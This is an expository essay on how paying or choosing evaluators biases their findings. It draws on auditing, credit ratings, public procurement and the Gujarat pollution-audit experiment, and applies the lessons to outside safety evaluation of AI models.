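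Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people with a conflict of interest know that their judgements are biased. Participants with a tie to an interested party gave biased judgements in public, and also in private, where they had clear incentives to be objective. The public and private judgements agreed, which is good evidence that a tie can change what someone honestly thinks. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in real audits, where people have training, written standards and colleagues who check their work.

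An auditor's job may make the bias worse because the auditor approves or rejects accounts that the client has drafted, and people are more willing to go along with someone else's biased proposal than to make one of their own. An AI evaluator is in the same position when it reviews a developer's risk report, but not when it designs its own tests.

The other feature is that audits recur. Moore and colleagues sketch how a relationship could go wrong over four years. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor lets that pass too because objecting would mean having to explain the first year's decision. In the third, the auditor endorses a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it, and by the fourth, the two are hiding it together. Similarly, an AI evaluator that had accepted a weak argument for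 one model's safety could find it awkward to reject the same argument for the next model.

The threat of exposure does little to deter people who do not know they are slanting a report. Moore and colleagues add that those who half know will certainly lose a client's goodwill now by being honest, but only risk disgrace years later by going along with the client. People choosing between a certain loss and a gamble tend to gamble. As a remedy, the psychologists favour making auditors accountable inside the firm to expert colleagues whose respect they need and whose opinions they cannot guess in advance. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron, had an internal group of that kind, but the firm's leaders overruled its advice on the Enron account.

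Unconscious bias is also very hard to prove in a single case, because it leaves no incriminating memo. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, held hearings on whether consulting work had compromised auditors. Commissioners wanted an email or memo that showed corruption, and the industry's representatives replied that nobody had produced evidence of a single tainted audit. Moore and colleagues compare this demand to asking for proof that smoking caused one particular smoker's cancer.

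That point is fair, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, as its critics noticed. Nelson, an accounting scholar, argued that reformers should trust the profession and collect more data before changing the system. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The psychologists conceded that they had only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

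### What keeps evaluators honest

Concern for reputation is the main deterrent to biased findings. In the ratings model of Bolton and colleagues, an agency that privately thinks an investment is bad weighs its fee against the future profits it would lose if investors caught it lying, multiplied by the chance that the investment will default. It inflates the rating when the fee is larger. The deterrent is therefore weakest in a boom, when few investments default and more investors take ratings on trust. It is also weaker when the agency expects little future business. In a two-period version of the model, an agency with a one in ten chance of exposure will stay honest only if future profits are worth more than ten times today's profits.

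For simplicity, the model assumes that a default always reveals whether the agency lied, which the paper calls "somewhat extreme". This assumption fits AI less well than bonds, because bond defaults are public. If an evaluator underestimates a model's hacking ability, the error may never show, or may show only in a crime that investigators cannot trace to the model.

Reputation also works better when honest work is profitable. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) models an agency that could save money by issuing random ratings, but would get away with it only once because the truth comes out at the end of each period. If the agency values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, it will do the work properly as long as an honest rating costs less than 90 per cent of the fee. Competition that pushed fees down to cost would leave it with no future profits to protect.

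Courts can also increase what an evaluator loses if its slanting is exposed, although lawmakers have sometimes reduced that loss. Before 1995, an American court could make an auditor with a small share of the blame for a securities fraud pay for all of the damage, for instance when the client had gone bankrupt. A 1995 law, supported by the accounting industry, generally limited auditors to paying their own share. If the damage is $100 million and the auditor is 10 per cent to blame, its possible loss falls from $100 million to $10 million. With the same $600,000 to gain, slanting used to be profitable only if the chance of exposure was below 0.6 per cent, but now it is profitable if the chance is below 6 per cent. Rating agencies long had even less to fear from lawsuits. They were exempt from one of the main liability rules for securities, and they won most of the cases against them, partly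 by arguing that ratings were free speech.

Finally, a developer may share more information with an evaluator it has chosen and paid than with an independent one, and this can improve accuracy more than the lost independence reduces it. Suppose an independent evaluator's results are unbiased with a standard deviation of 10 points, while a hired evaluator's results are 4 points too favourable with a standard deviation of 3. The root-mean-square error (the square root of bias squared plus standard deviation squared) is 10 points for the independent evaluator and 5 for the hired one, so the hired evaluator is the better choice for a single estimate. But over many tests the independent evaluator's errors would average out and the hired evaluator's bias would not, so a regulator comparing many models against a fixed limit could still be better off with independent evaluators.

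### Is it always worse when the assessed firm pays?

Some economists think critics worry too much about who pays. Cole and Cooley compare a market where investors buy ratings with one where issuers do. Investors tend to buy too little information, because each would rather wait for someone else to buy it and then learn it for free. An issuer doesn't have this problem, because it gains from a good rating on every bond it sells. If the issuer must publish whatever the agency finds, the result is as efficient as the best possible investor-pays system. If it can hide bad ratings, the published ratings are less informative, and issuers may spend too much on ratings in the hope of getting one worth publishing.

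Cole and Cooley concede that the conditions for an efficient outcome are "unlikely to be met in practice". But their condition for issuers concerns disclosure, so requiring firms to publish every rating could do more good than changing who pays. Bolton and colleagues reach a similar answer with a model in which fees paid in advance remove the agency's reason to inflate a rating, and compulsory publication removes the issuer's opportunity to shop for a better one. Evaluators' customers might heed their warning that an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work, so someone must also check its methods.

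Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, finds that having issuers pay for ratings leads to better outcomes than having investors pay. Ratings also become more informative when good borrowers could go to a bank instead, because an agency that gave everyone the same vague grade would lose its best customers. However, the model assumes that the agency can credibly commit to full disclosure, which excludes much of what critics fear. An AI developer with a strong safety record might likewise prefer a strict evaluator that could distinguish it from its rivals, if customers or governments rewarded the difference.

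Cole and Cooley blame regulators for much of what went wrong with ratings. American rules have tied what banks may hold to credit ratings since the 1930s, and later rules did the same for pension funds and others. A fund that may buy only top-rated bonds, but wants the higher return on riskier ones, wants risky bonds to get top ratings. Neither the issuer nor the buyer then wants an accurate rating, so it makes no difference which of them pays. Opp, Opp and Harris (2010) reach a compatible result in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. In their model, agencies paid by issuers generally publish informative ratings, but if the regulatory advantage of a high rating is large enough, they stop gathering information and sell inflated ratings.

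Cole and Cooley (2014) called much of the regulatory obsession with issuers' payments "a distraction" in an earlier version of *Rating Agencies*. The 2023 version discloses that Cooley once sat on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's rating business. That is a conflict of interest in the sense used here, but it is not a reason to dismiss the mathematics. A more serious weakness is that the paper assumes the truth about every issuer becomes public at the end of each period, which makes reputation look like a stronger constraint than it would be for AI. The warning about regulators still seems right. If a law gave developers some legal protection in return for a favourable assessment, they would have a new reason to seek out lenient assessors.

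### How to tell the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism should leave a different pattern in the evidence and respond to a different remedy.

| Mechanism | Pattern to look for | What should reduce the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat business | The same evaluator is kinder to clients that can offer it more future work or access | A fixed term without renewal, or a greater chance of exposure |
| Shopping | Unpublished results are worse than published ones, especially where random error is large | Publication of every result |
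| Choosing a lenient evaluator | Some evaluators are lenient with everybody, and they get more invitations | Random assignment of evaluators |
| Limited scope or access | Results hold up when others repeat the same tests, but wider tests find more problems | More time and access |
| Unconscious bias | Private estimates match published ones, and the tilt is largest where the evidence is ambiguous | An end to the tie; heavier penalties do little |

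A favourable average doesn't prove that choosing or paying evaluators biased their findings, because developers might invite evaluators mainly for their safest models. A backcheck, in which a second independent team measures the same thing again, can show whether a favourable result reflects a good model or a generous evaluator. It can also test whether payment mainly buys better access to information. If it does, a paid evaluator's results should be closer to the backcheck than an unpaid evaluator's, with errors in both directions.

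Repeat business and unconscious bias are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since both make an evaluator more lenient toward its own client. Researchers could study what happens when lenient evaluators become more likely to be caught or face harsher penalties. Those that are deliberately lenient to win repeat business should become stricter at once, while those that are unconsciously biased should change little. Researchers could also study evaluators that had tested some models for developers and others for a government. If they were equally lenient in both jobs, the more likely explanation would be that developers chose evaluators that were already lenient.

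Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund removes several possible sources of bias at once, so findings might become harsher without anyone learning which source had mattered. Bolton and colleagues suggest a cleaner comparison from credit markets. Standard & Poor's and Moody's both rate virtually every corporate bond that has a rating, so a company has little opportunity to choose whichever gives the better grade, and inflated grades would point to the conflict of interest itself. No AI evaluator has comparable coverage, because any developer can decline to take part.

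## How do researchers measure bias in choosing suppliers and evaluators?

Economists have measured favouritism most closely in public procurement, where governments buy goods, services and building work. An official who decides which firms may bid for a contract can steer it to a friend or a political donor, much as a developer that picks its own evaluators can steer the work to a lenient one. Procurement is also far easier to study than AI evaluation, because governments publish records of hundreds of thousands of contracts and the rules often change abruptly at a certain contract value, known as a threshold. Officials must usually let any firm bid for contracts above the threshold, but they may choose whom to invite for those below it, a freedom researchers call discretion.

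A favoured supplier tends to charge more or do worse work. Baranek and Titl (2024), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that favouritism toward politically connected Czech firms raised contract prices by 6 per cent of the estimated cost without improving quality. A favoured evaluator, however, may be cheap, punctual and expert, and do harm only by being lenient, which contract prices don't reveal. Procurement studies are therefore a good guide to spotting suspicious uses of discretion, but researchers measure leniency by comparing the scores that different evaluators give the same products.

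### Contracts just under the threshold

Officials who want discretion over who wins a contract can set its estimated value just below the threshold for open bidding. If many do so, a chart of contract values will have a spike there, which economists call bunching. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) looked for bunching after a Czech reform of July 2006 created thresholds where there had been none. The reform let officials skip open bidding for building work worth less than 20 million crowns (about $1 million) if they invited at least five firms of their choice.

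The full study, which Palguta (2016) includes as a chapter, covers more than 45,000 contracts. The researchers sorted the building contracts by value into ranges of 250,000 crowns and drew a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the three ranges just below the threshold. From the curve, they estimated that each of those three ranges would have held about 62 contracts if nobody had manipulated the values. Together, the three ranges held 581 more contracts than estimated.

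The smooth curve is the weak point of this method, because officials like round numbers and there might have been a small spike at 20 million without any threshold. The researchers therefore compared each step with the same step before the reform. By that measure, the number of building contracts in the last step below the threshold rose by 156 per cent, which is still a large increase but smaller than the curve had suggested. The spike also stayed at 20 million crowns from 2007 to 2010 while construction prices rose, so it is unlikely that public bodies simply needed many projects of that size.

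Bunching shows that officials wanted discretion, but some may only have wanted to avoid paperwork. To investigate motive, Palguta and Pertold looked at which firms won. Czech law at the time let companies issue shares without recording who held them, so an official could secretly own part of a bidder. After the reform, companies with such shares became about three times as likely to win building contracts just below the threshold, a rise of about 3 percentage points. When they won, the price relative to the official estimate was 8.9 percentage points higher than when firms with traceable owners won. For goods, whose prices are easier to check, the researchers found less bunching and no significant shift to anonymous firms. All this fits corruption, but the data don't cover the quality of the finished work, so the more expensive contracts may have bought better buildings.

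A moving threshold allows a stronger test. In Colombia, the thresholds depend on each public body's budget and rise every January with the minimum wage. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *Discretion at the Margin*, matched about 512,000 purchases to the thresholds that applied to each buyer in each year. The simplest procedure covers purchases up to the small-purchase threshold, and open tenders normally begin at a higher one. Just below the small-purchase threshold, they found 49,631 more purchases than a smooth curve predicted. This excess made up 86 per cent of all purchases within 5 per cent below the threshold.

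They then looked for spikes where there should be none. They found no spike at the previous year's threshold. Consulting contracts, which go through the same kind of contest at any value, did not bunch below the tender threshold. Some other procedures without a value limit bunched about a tenth as much, probably because officials budget to familiar figures. Chile, which the researchers studied for comparison, abolished one of its thresholds in 2024, and they found no bunching around that value in 2025–26.

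These methods are less good at showing what officials would otherwise have done. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, point out that an official can get under a threshold either by shrinking a contract or by splitting it into several. If officials only shrank contracts, the number missing from just above the threshold would match the excess below it. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found that the missing contracts accounted for only 31 per cent of the excess in small purchases, and the split purchases they detected explained little of the rest.

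A similar test could work for AI in principle. If a law required outside evaluation only for models above a certain size, a cluster of models just under that size would be a warning sign. But the Colombian researchers had 167,349 purchases near one threshold, while the leading developers release a handful of models a year, which may be too few to reveal a cluster.

### Contracts on either side of the threshold

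Researchers can also measure the effect of discretion by comparing contracts just above and just below a threshold. A contract for €299,000 should be much like one for €301,000. If officials may choose the bidders only below €300,000, a sudden difference in results at that point is probably due to discretion. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) studied Italian public works. Discretion made it significantly more likely that the same firm would win repeatedly from the same public body, which looks like favouritism. But in their summary on VoxEU, an economics site, the researchers report no effect on the number of bidders, the size of the winning discount, or how much the parties renegotiated the cost. Repeat winners also delivered faster.

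The comparison is invalid if officials can choose which side of the threshold a contract falls on. The Italian team checked for this and dropped road works, where contract values seemed to bunch near the threshold. That was right, but it means the reassuring result comes only from kinds of work where officials were not visibly manipulating the values.

In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) examined a 2011 Hungarian reform that let public bodies avoid open auctions for purchases below 25 million forints, about $90,000. In a simple comparison at the threshold, prices were 9 per cent higher below it and winning firms were about 32 per cent less productive. But contract values bunched below the threshold only after the reform. Szucs therefore used pre-reform data to estimate which purchases had moved below the threshold, and a model of officials' choices to remove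 the effect of that movement from the comparison.

After this correction, discretion raised prices by 8 per cent and lowered the winners' productivity by 12 per cent. More than half of the original productivity gap came from which buyers ended up below the threshold, because those who would have hired less productive firms anyway were the most eager to avoid auctions. Buyers would give up 25 percentage points more of the contract's value to gain discretion when a politically connected firm took part. The published article, Szucs (2024), *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, also concludes that discretion benefits firms connected to the governing party.

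### Does discretion make results worse?

In Italy, manipulating the values of public works contracts seems to have improved the results. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues (2022) studied contracts from 2000 to 2005, including the manipulated ones. They estimated how the manipulated contracts turned out by subtracting the expected results of ordinary contracts from the total. Suppose that 100 contracts sit just below a threshold, that 60 of them would have been there anyway, and that ordinary contracts of that size run 50 days late. If the 100 contracts run 44 days late on average, their delays total 4,400 days. The 60 ordinary contracts account for 3,000 of those days, which leaves 1,400 for the other 40, or 35 days each.

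The researchers used this method to find that manipulated projects took less time and had shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. Officials were using their discretion to rehire suppliers who were less likely to go bankrupt. When a 2006 reform moved the threshold, officials manipulated less and results got worse, which suggests that the better results were not just due to manipulators picking easier projects.

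Coviello and colleagues suggest that discretion does more good where institutions are strong and the rules unusually strict, as in Italy. They also note that the Czech and Hungarian studies had no data on how the work turned out. In a study with data only on prices and winners, a good long-term supplier will tend to look like a favoured one. Repeatedly hiring the same evaluator is likewise weak evidence of bias, since a developer may do so because the evaluator is good.

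Evidence from other places is less favourable to discretion. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, studied changes to the Czech thresholds in 2012 and 2016 and found that limiting discretion lowered final prices. In Colombia, purchases manipulated to fall just under the tender threshold drew an average of 3.5 bidders, compared with 7.0 for those just above it. But ordinary purchases of the same size drew almost as few, so the loss of competition seems to come from the lighter procedure rather than the manipulation. There was a clearer sign of favouritism at the small-purchase threshold, where 28.7 per cent of manipulated purchases went to a regular supplier, compared with 22.2 per cent of ordinary purchases of that size.

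In *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement*, Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test using a confidential database of Italian firms and officials under investigation for corruption. They found that discretionary awards were associated with corruption only when officials had also limited competition. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a developer's freedom to choose its evaluator should be most worrying when nobody else can examine the model.

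### Comparing evaluators' scores

To measure leniency, researchers need several evaluators to score the same products. They can then split each score into parts:

score = quality of product + strictness of evaluator + b × (paid by this firm) + error

Strictness here is the number of points an evaluator habitually adds to every score, so it is negative for a harsh marker. The term "paid by this firm" is 1 if the product's maker pays the evaluator and 0 if not. The payment effect, b, is the number of extra points a paying firm gets. Error is random variation in the score.

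Suppose evaluator A works for firm X and evaluator B works for firm Y (these are not the A and B of the hacking example). Each scores both firms' models for safety.

| | X's model | Y's model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A, paid by X | 80 | 70 |
| Evaluator B, paid by Y | 74 | 76 |

A scores X's model 10 points ahead. A's strictness affects both of its scores equally and cancels out, so, ignoring chance, this lead is the true quality gap plus the payment effect, b. B scores X's model 2 points behind, which is the true gap minus b. Adding 10 and −2 gives 8, twice the true gap, so X's model is 4 points better. Subtracting −2 from 10 gives 12, twice b, so b is 6 points.

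If each firm published only the report it had paid for, readers would see 80 for X and 76 for Y. Both scores are 6 points too high, so readers would still rank the models correctly and get the gap between them right. But the scores could mislead anyone deciding whether a model was safe enough. With a pass mark of 75, both models would pass on the paid scores but fail on the unpaid scores of 74 and 70.

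The four scores give only the average payment effect across the two evaluators, which is 6 points. If A had added 9 points for its client and B only 3, the estimated effect would still be 6, but the true quality gap would be 1 point instead of 4. The scores also cannot show whether A was generous to X or harsh to X's rival. If chance typically moves each score by 3 points, the estimated effect has a standard error of 3 points too, so an apparent effect of 6 could quite possibly be due to chance. Nine independent sets of four scores would cut the standard error to 1 point.

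With many products and evaluators, a regression solves all the equations at once, provided that the evaluators overlap, meaning that some score products from firms that do not pay them. Developers have little reason to arrange that. Drug research has more overlap because different sponsors often run trials of the same pair of drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) used such trials to show that a psychiatric drug looks substantially more effective when its manufacturer sponsors the trial.

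AI researchers have used a similar equation to study language models that score models' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) replaces the payment term with one for answers that the judging model wrote itself. This term measures how many more points a judge gives its own answer than an equally good answer it didn't write. Without the control for quality, a judge that wrote the best answers would look biased for scoring them highly.

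### What can mislead

Even a precise estimate of b can misstate the effect of payment, because firms choose evaluators that suit them. Suppose X's model is better at refusing harmful requests in English than in other languages, A tests only in English, and X hired A for that reason. B tests in several languages, which suits Y. A and B could produce the four scores in the table without either scoring its client more leniently. The strictness term corrects for an evaluator that is lenient with every firm, but not for one whose method favors a particular firm's product.

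Paid evaluators may also know more because they have better access, so A's 80 could be accurate and B's 74 the result of a hurried test. Better access can also hide a real bias. If payment lowers a client's score by 6 points in a test of dangerous abilities, but better access reveals enough additional abilities to raise it by 6, then b is zero and payment appears not to bias the score.

Unfavourable reports may also go unpublished. If chance typically moves a score by 7 points, a firm that pays for three honest tests and publishes only the best will gain about 6 points on average. A researcher who compared the published scores with unpaid ones would find the same b as before, although no evaluator had favoured anybody. Oostrom found that unpublished results were an important part of the sponsorship effect in drug trials, and that pre-registration (publicly declaring a trial before running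 it) may reduce the problem.

Researchers have three main checks on these errors: backchecks, random assignment of evaluators to firms, and a look at how the products fared later.

| Problem | Backcheck | Random assignment | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm chose an evaluator whose method suits its product | Exposes the tilt if the second team uses a broader method | Removes it, since a lottery makes the match | Faults turn up in areas the method did not cover |
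| The paid evaluator knows more | Shows whose score was closer, if the second team has equal access | Helps only if every evaluator gets the same access | The better-informed evaluator's scores predict trouble better |
| Unfavourable reports go unpublished | Shows that published scores are too high, but not how many are missing | Prevents shopping if the firm cannot order extra tests and must publish | Products do worse than their published scores implied |

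Backchecks are the cheapest of the three methods, because a second team only has to repeat a random sample of the work. A single backcheck proves little, because two honest scores can differ by chance. If chance moves each team's score by 3 points, the two scores will typically differ by about 4 points, so a 6-point difference is unremarkable. Over 20 backchecks, the average difference would have a standard error of just under 1 point, and a consistent 6-point difference would be obvious. In AI, the developer would also have to keep the tested version of the model available, since a later version might actually be safer.

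Random assignment is the most reliable method, as in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. To separate the effect of choosing evaluators from that of paying them, researchers would need four groups: firms that choose and pay their evaluator, firms that only choose, firms that only pay, and firms that do neither. A lottery would pick the evaluator when the firm doesn't, and a common fund would pay when the firm doesn't. Comparing groups that differ only in who pays, or only in who chooses, would isolate each effect. An evaluator picked by lottery might still go easy on a firm that could hire it for other work.

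Later outcomes are useful because neither the firm nor the evaluator writes them. The Italian researchers could judge officials' choices by whether the work was late or over budget. Corruption investigations are less reliable because they depend on whom the police decide to investigate. Incidents involving AI models have a similar problem, since a popular model will be involved in more of them than an obscure one with the same faults. Incident records can also make an accurate evaluator appear to have exaggerated, if its strict report led the developer to add safeguards that prevented trouble.

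## What happened when the choice or payment of auditors was changed?

Governments have rarely taken the choice or payment of auditors away from the firms they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited firm hired its auditor directly. They had just spent two years changing that arrangement for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The best-known change in payment alone went the other way. In 1974 the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging the investors who read its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In both cases, the results can be compared with those of a second party that had measured the same chimneys or rated the same bonds. AI evaluation has so far lacked such a comparison.

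### Gujarat's old audit system

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat began with a lawsuit by farmers over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. The state's High Court responded in 1996 by ordering heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

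The court had anticipated conflicts of interest, so auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for a false report. A plant that filed no audit risked losing its water and electricity. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator gave most reports only a cursory review.

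Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and some people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The researchers estimated that taking and analysing the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the samples, and the plants were paying for a report with acceptable numbers on it.

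### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator on all the plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, that needed an audit by a private firm. They split the plants at random, then removed those that turned out not to need an audit. That left 240 plants under the old system and 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
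- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. The average was still 45,000.

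The colleges never audited plants of this kind commercially, so they had no clients to please. Near the end of the second year, they also backchecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know their work might be checked. This sample was not fully random, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors were also working under the new system.

### What the auditors reported

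The clearest results are for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. For most plants, the auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

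| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of readings within the limit in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The backchecks showed that the true readings did not cluster just under the limit, and some were far below it. This rules out two innocent explanations for the cluster in the auditors' reports: that plants spent just enough on filters to pass, or that the regulator set a limit most plants could narrowly meet. Some of the auditors' errors even made plants look dirtier than they were. Duflo and colleagues suggest this happened because auditors found it cheaper to write down a narrow pass than to measure and document a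 very clean plant.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 85 per cent of readings across all the pollutants were within the limit, when only about 56 per cent were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent and the average understatement of pollution by nearly 70 per cent. It did not end false reporting, as the 39 per cent in the table shows.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the reform didn't work merely by replacing bad auditors with good ones. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the difference was about 27 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. The evidence is weaker when the researchers measure each firm's errors against the backchecks, a stricter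 test for which they had far fewer readings. On that test, the improvement within firms was about 0.15 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in eight.

This pattern helps separate the possible causes of bias. An auditor with a lenient method would be lenient under both systems. Unconscious bias also poorly explains why auditors charged too little to cover the cost of the samples, or why their readings clustered where the true ones did not. Most of the bias in Gujarat was probably deliberate, or at least came from auditors who knew they had not done the work. AI evaluators do run their tests, and they compete more on expertise than on price. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what paid assessors will do when nobody checks them than about subtler pressures on honest ones.

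### What the plants did

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey of both groups found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with assigned auditors. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. Part of it came from a few plants under the old system with extremely high readings. Capping the highest 1 per cent of readings shrinks the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers think the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had histories of violations.

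The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose. The dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant less than 50 per cent over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. For plants more than ten times over the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water.

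An honest evaluation of an AI model would similarly change a developer's behaviour only if a regulator, a customer or the company's own board acted on bad results. The evaluation also has to take place. Even with the threat of disconnection, around three in ten of Gujarat's plants filed no audit in either year, under either system, and dirty plants may have been especially likely not to file. AI developers who decline an outside evaluation usually risk much less than those plants did.

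### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers in Gujarat introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together because 473 plants were too few to test each separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much each change contributed, or whether it matters more who chooses the auditor or who pays.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depended on the others. If plants could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with a central fund and backchecks. If nobody checked, an assigned auditor could take both the fee and a bribe. The fee alone gave auditors little reason to be honest. Doing the work properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers, but the new fee was only 21,000 above the average price under the old system. On average, an auditor who switched from inventing numbers to measuring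 would have been about 5,000 rupees worse off, unless it valued staying in the scheme.

There is some evidence about two parts of the new system. Under it, the pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, probably because plants were cleaning up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as pay for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened under the old system. The jump looks like an effect of the bonus, but the researchers did not randomise when the bonus began, so another change at the new year could have contributed.

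The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client backchecked started reporting more accurately at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. If this result is right, the risk of exposure can improve reporting even when firms choose and pay their auditors, as the simple theory of repeat business predicts.

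### What Gujarat kept

The regulator adopted most of the reform but left out the backchecks. In 2012, its leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks by academic auditors. A court had created the audit scheme, so the changes needed court approval, which took until 2015. 3ie dates the new rules to 23 January of that year. *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from J-PAL, the research network that ran the experiment, described a plan that still included double-checking the auditors' work.

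By 2019 nobody had started the on-site rechecks, according to 3ie. The regulator's officials checked the reports instead. A former official said the board had adopted only the practical suggestions and left the rest for later. No official gave a reason for the delay, but 3ie thought shortages of money and staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain it. Gujarat had therefore kept the assignment of auditors and the fee, but without the monitoring that the researchers argued stops assigned auditors from taking bribes or skipping the work.

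India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), reviewed the scheme for a 2022 report on air pollution. The report's chapter *Other important issues* confirms that the regulator still assigned auditors every year. CAG examined 26 plants' audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that air readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections or, where plants had them, its continuous monitors. The regulator had not followed up on missing data, and the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the purpose of the scheme. It did not say whether the mismatched readings were too low or just inaccurate, and it looked at industries such as power, steel and refining, whereas the experiment had mostly covered small and medium-sized textile plants. The review suggests neglect but does not show that auditors went back to falsely reporting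 that plants had passed.

Other states showed interest in the scheme but did not adopt it. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but kept rules under which plants certify their own compliance. Neither state had an existing corps of auditors to reassign or a court order supporting the change.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors. The rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They list, among an auditor's tasks, audits that the firm behind a project assigns to it, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Auditors must keep all information about a project confidential, and unauthorised disclosure is professional misconduct. An assigned auditor, though independent of the plant, would therefore not be free to tell its neighbours about an alarming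 finding.

### Why AI is harder to backcheck

The backchecks worked because the amount of dust a chimney gives off doesn't depend on who measures it. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, and if both teams measured 140 milligrams, the plant had passed. An evaluator's score on a fixed set of questions is nearly as easy to check if the second team gets the same version of the model and the same access.

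Checking whether a model is dangerous is much harder than checking a smoke reading. If one evaluator reports that a model can do 30 per cent of a set of hacking tasks and an independent second team gets 45 per cent, the first team missed something. But if the second team also gets 30 per cent, both may have missed the same thing. A backcheck of an AI evaluation can therefore expose an underestimate of danger, but two matching evaluations support a reassuring result much less than two matching smoke readings would.

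Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would have the same problem. Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors whose readings matched the backcheck. If AI evaluators earned a bonus for matching a second team's score, they would have a reason to choose the method the second team was likely to use, even if a more inventive one might find more. A bonus for finding serious problems that others could reproduce might avoid this, but it would bias evaluators towards raising alarms.

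Gujarat also had engineering colleges that could do the auditors' work without competing with them for contracts. AI has few evaluation organisations, so a second team might be a rival of the first or hope for an invitation from the same developer. A government institute with its own funding would come closest to the colleges' position.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

The change at S&P comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Its rival Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while S&P charged investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

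Before S&P switched in 1974, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. Moody's had already switched, so it served as a control. A stronger economy or a general fashion for generous ratings should have raised both agencies' ratings of the same bond. The comparison could still be misleading if S&P changed something else that year that affected its ratings, such as its staff or criteria.

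Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. This distortion was much smaller than the one in Gujarat. S&P had a national reputation to protect, and anyone could see when a bond it had rated highly defaulted.

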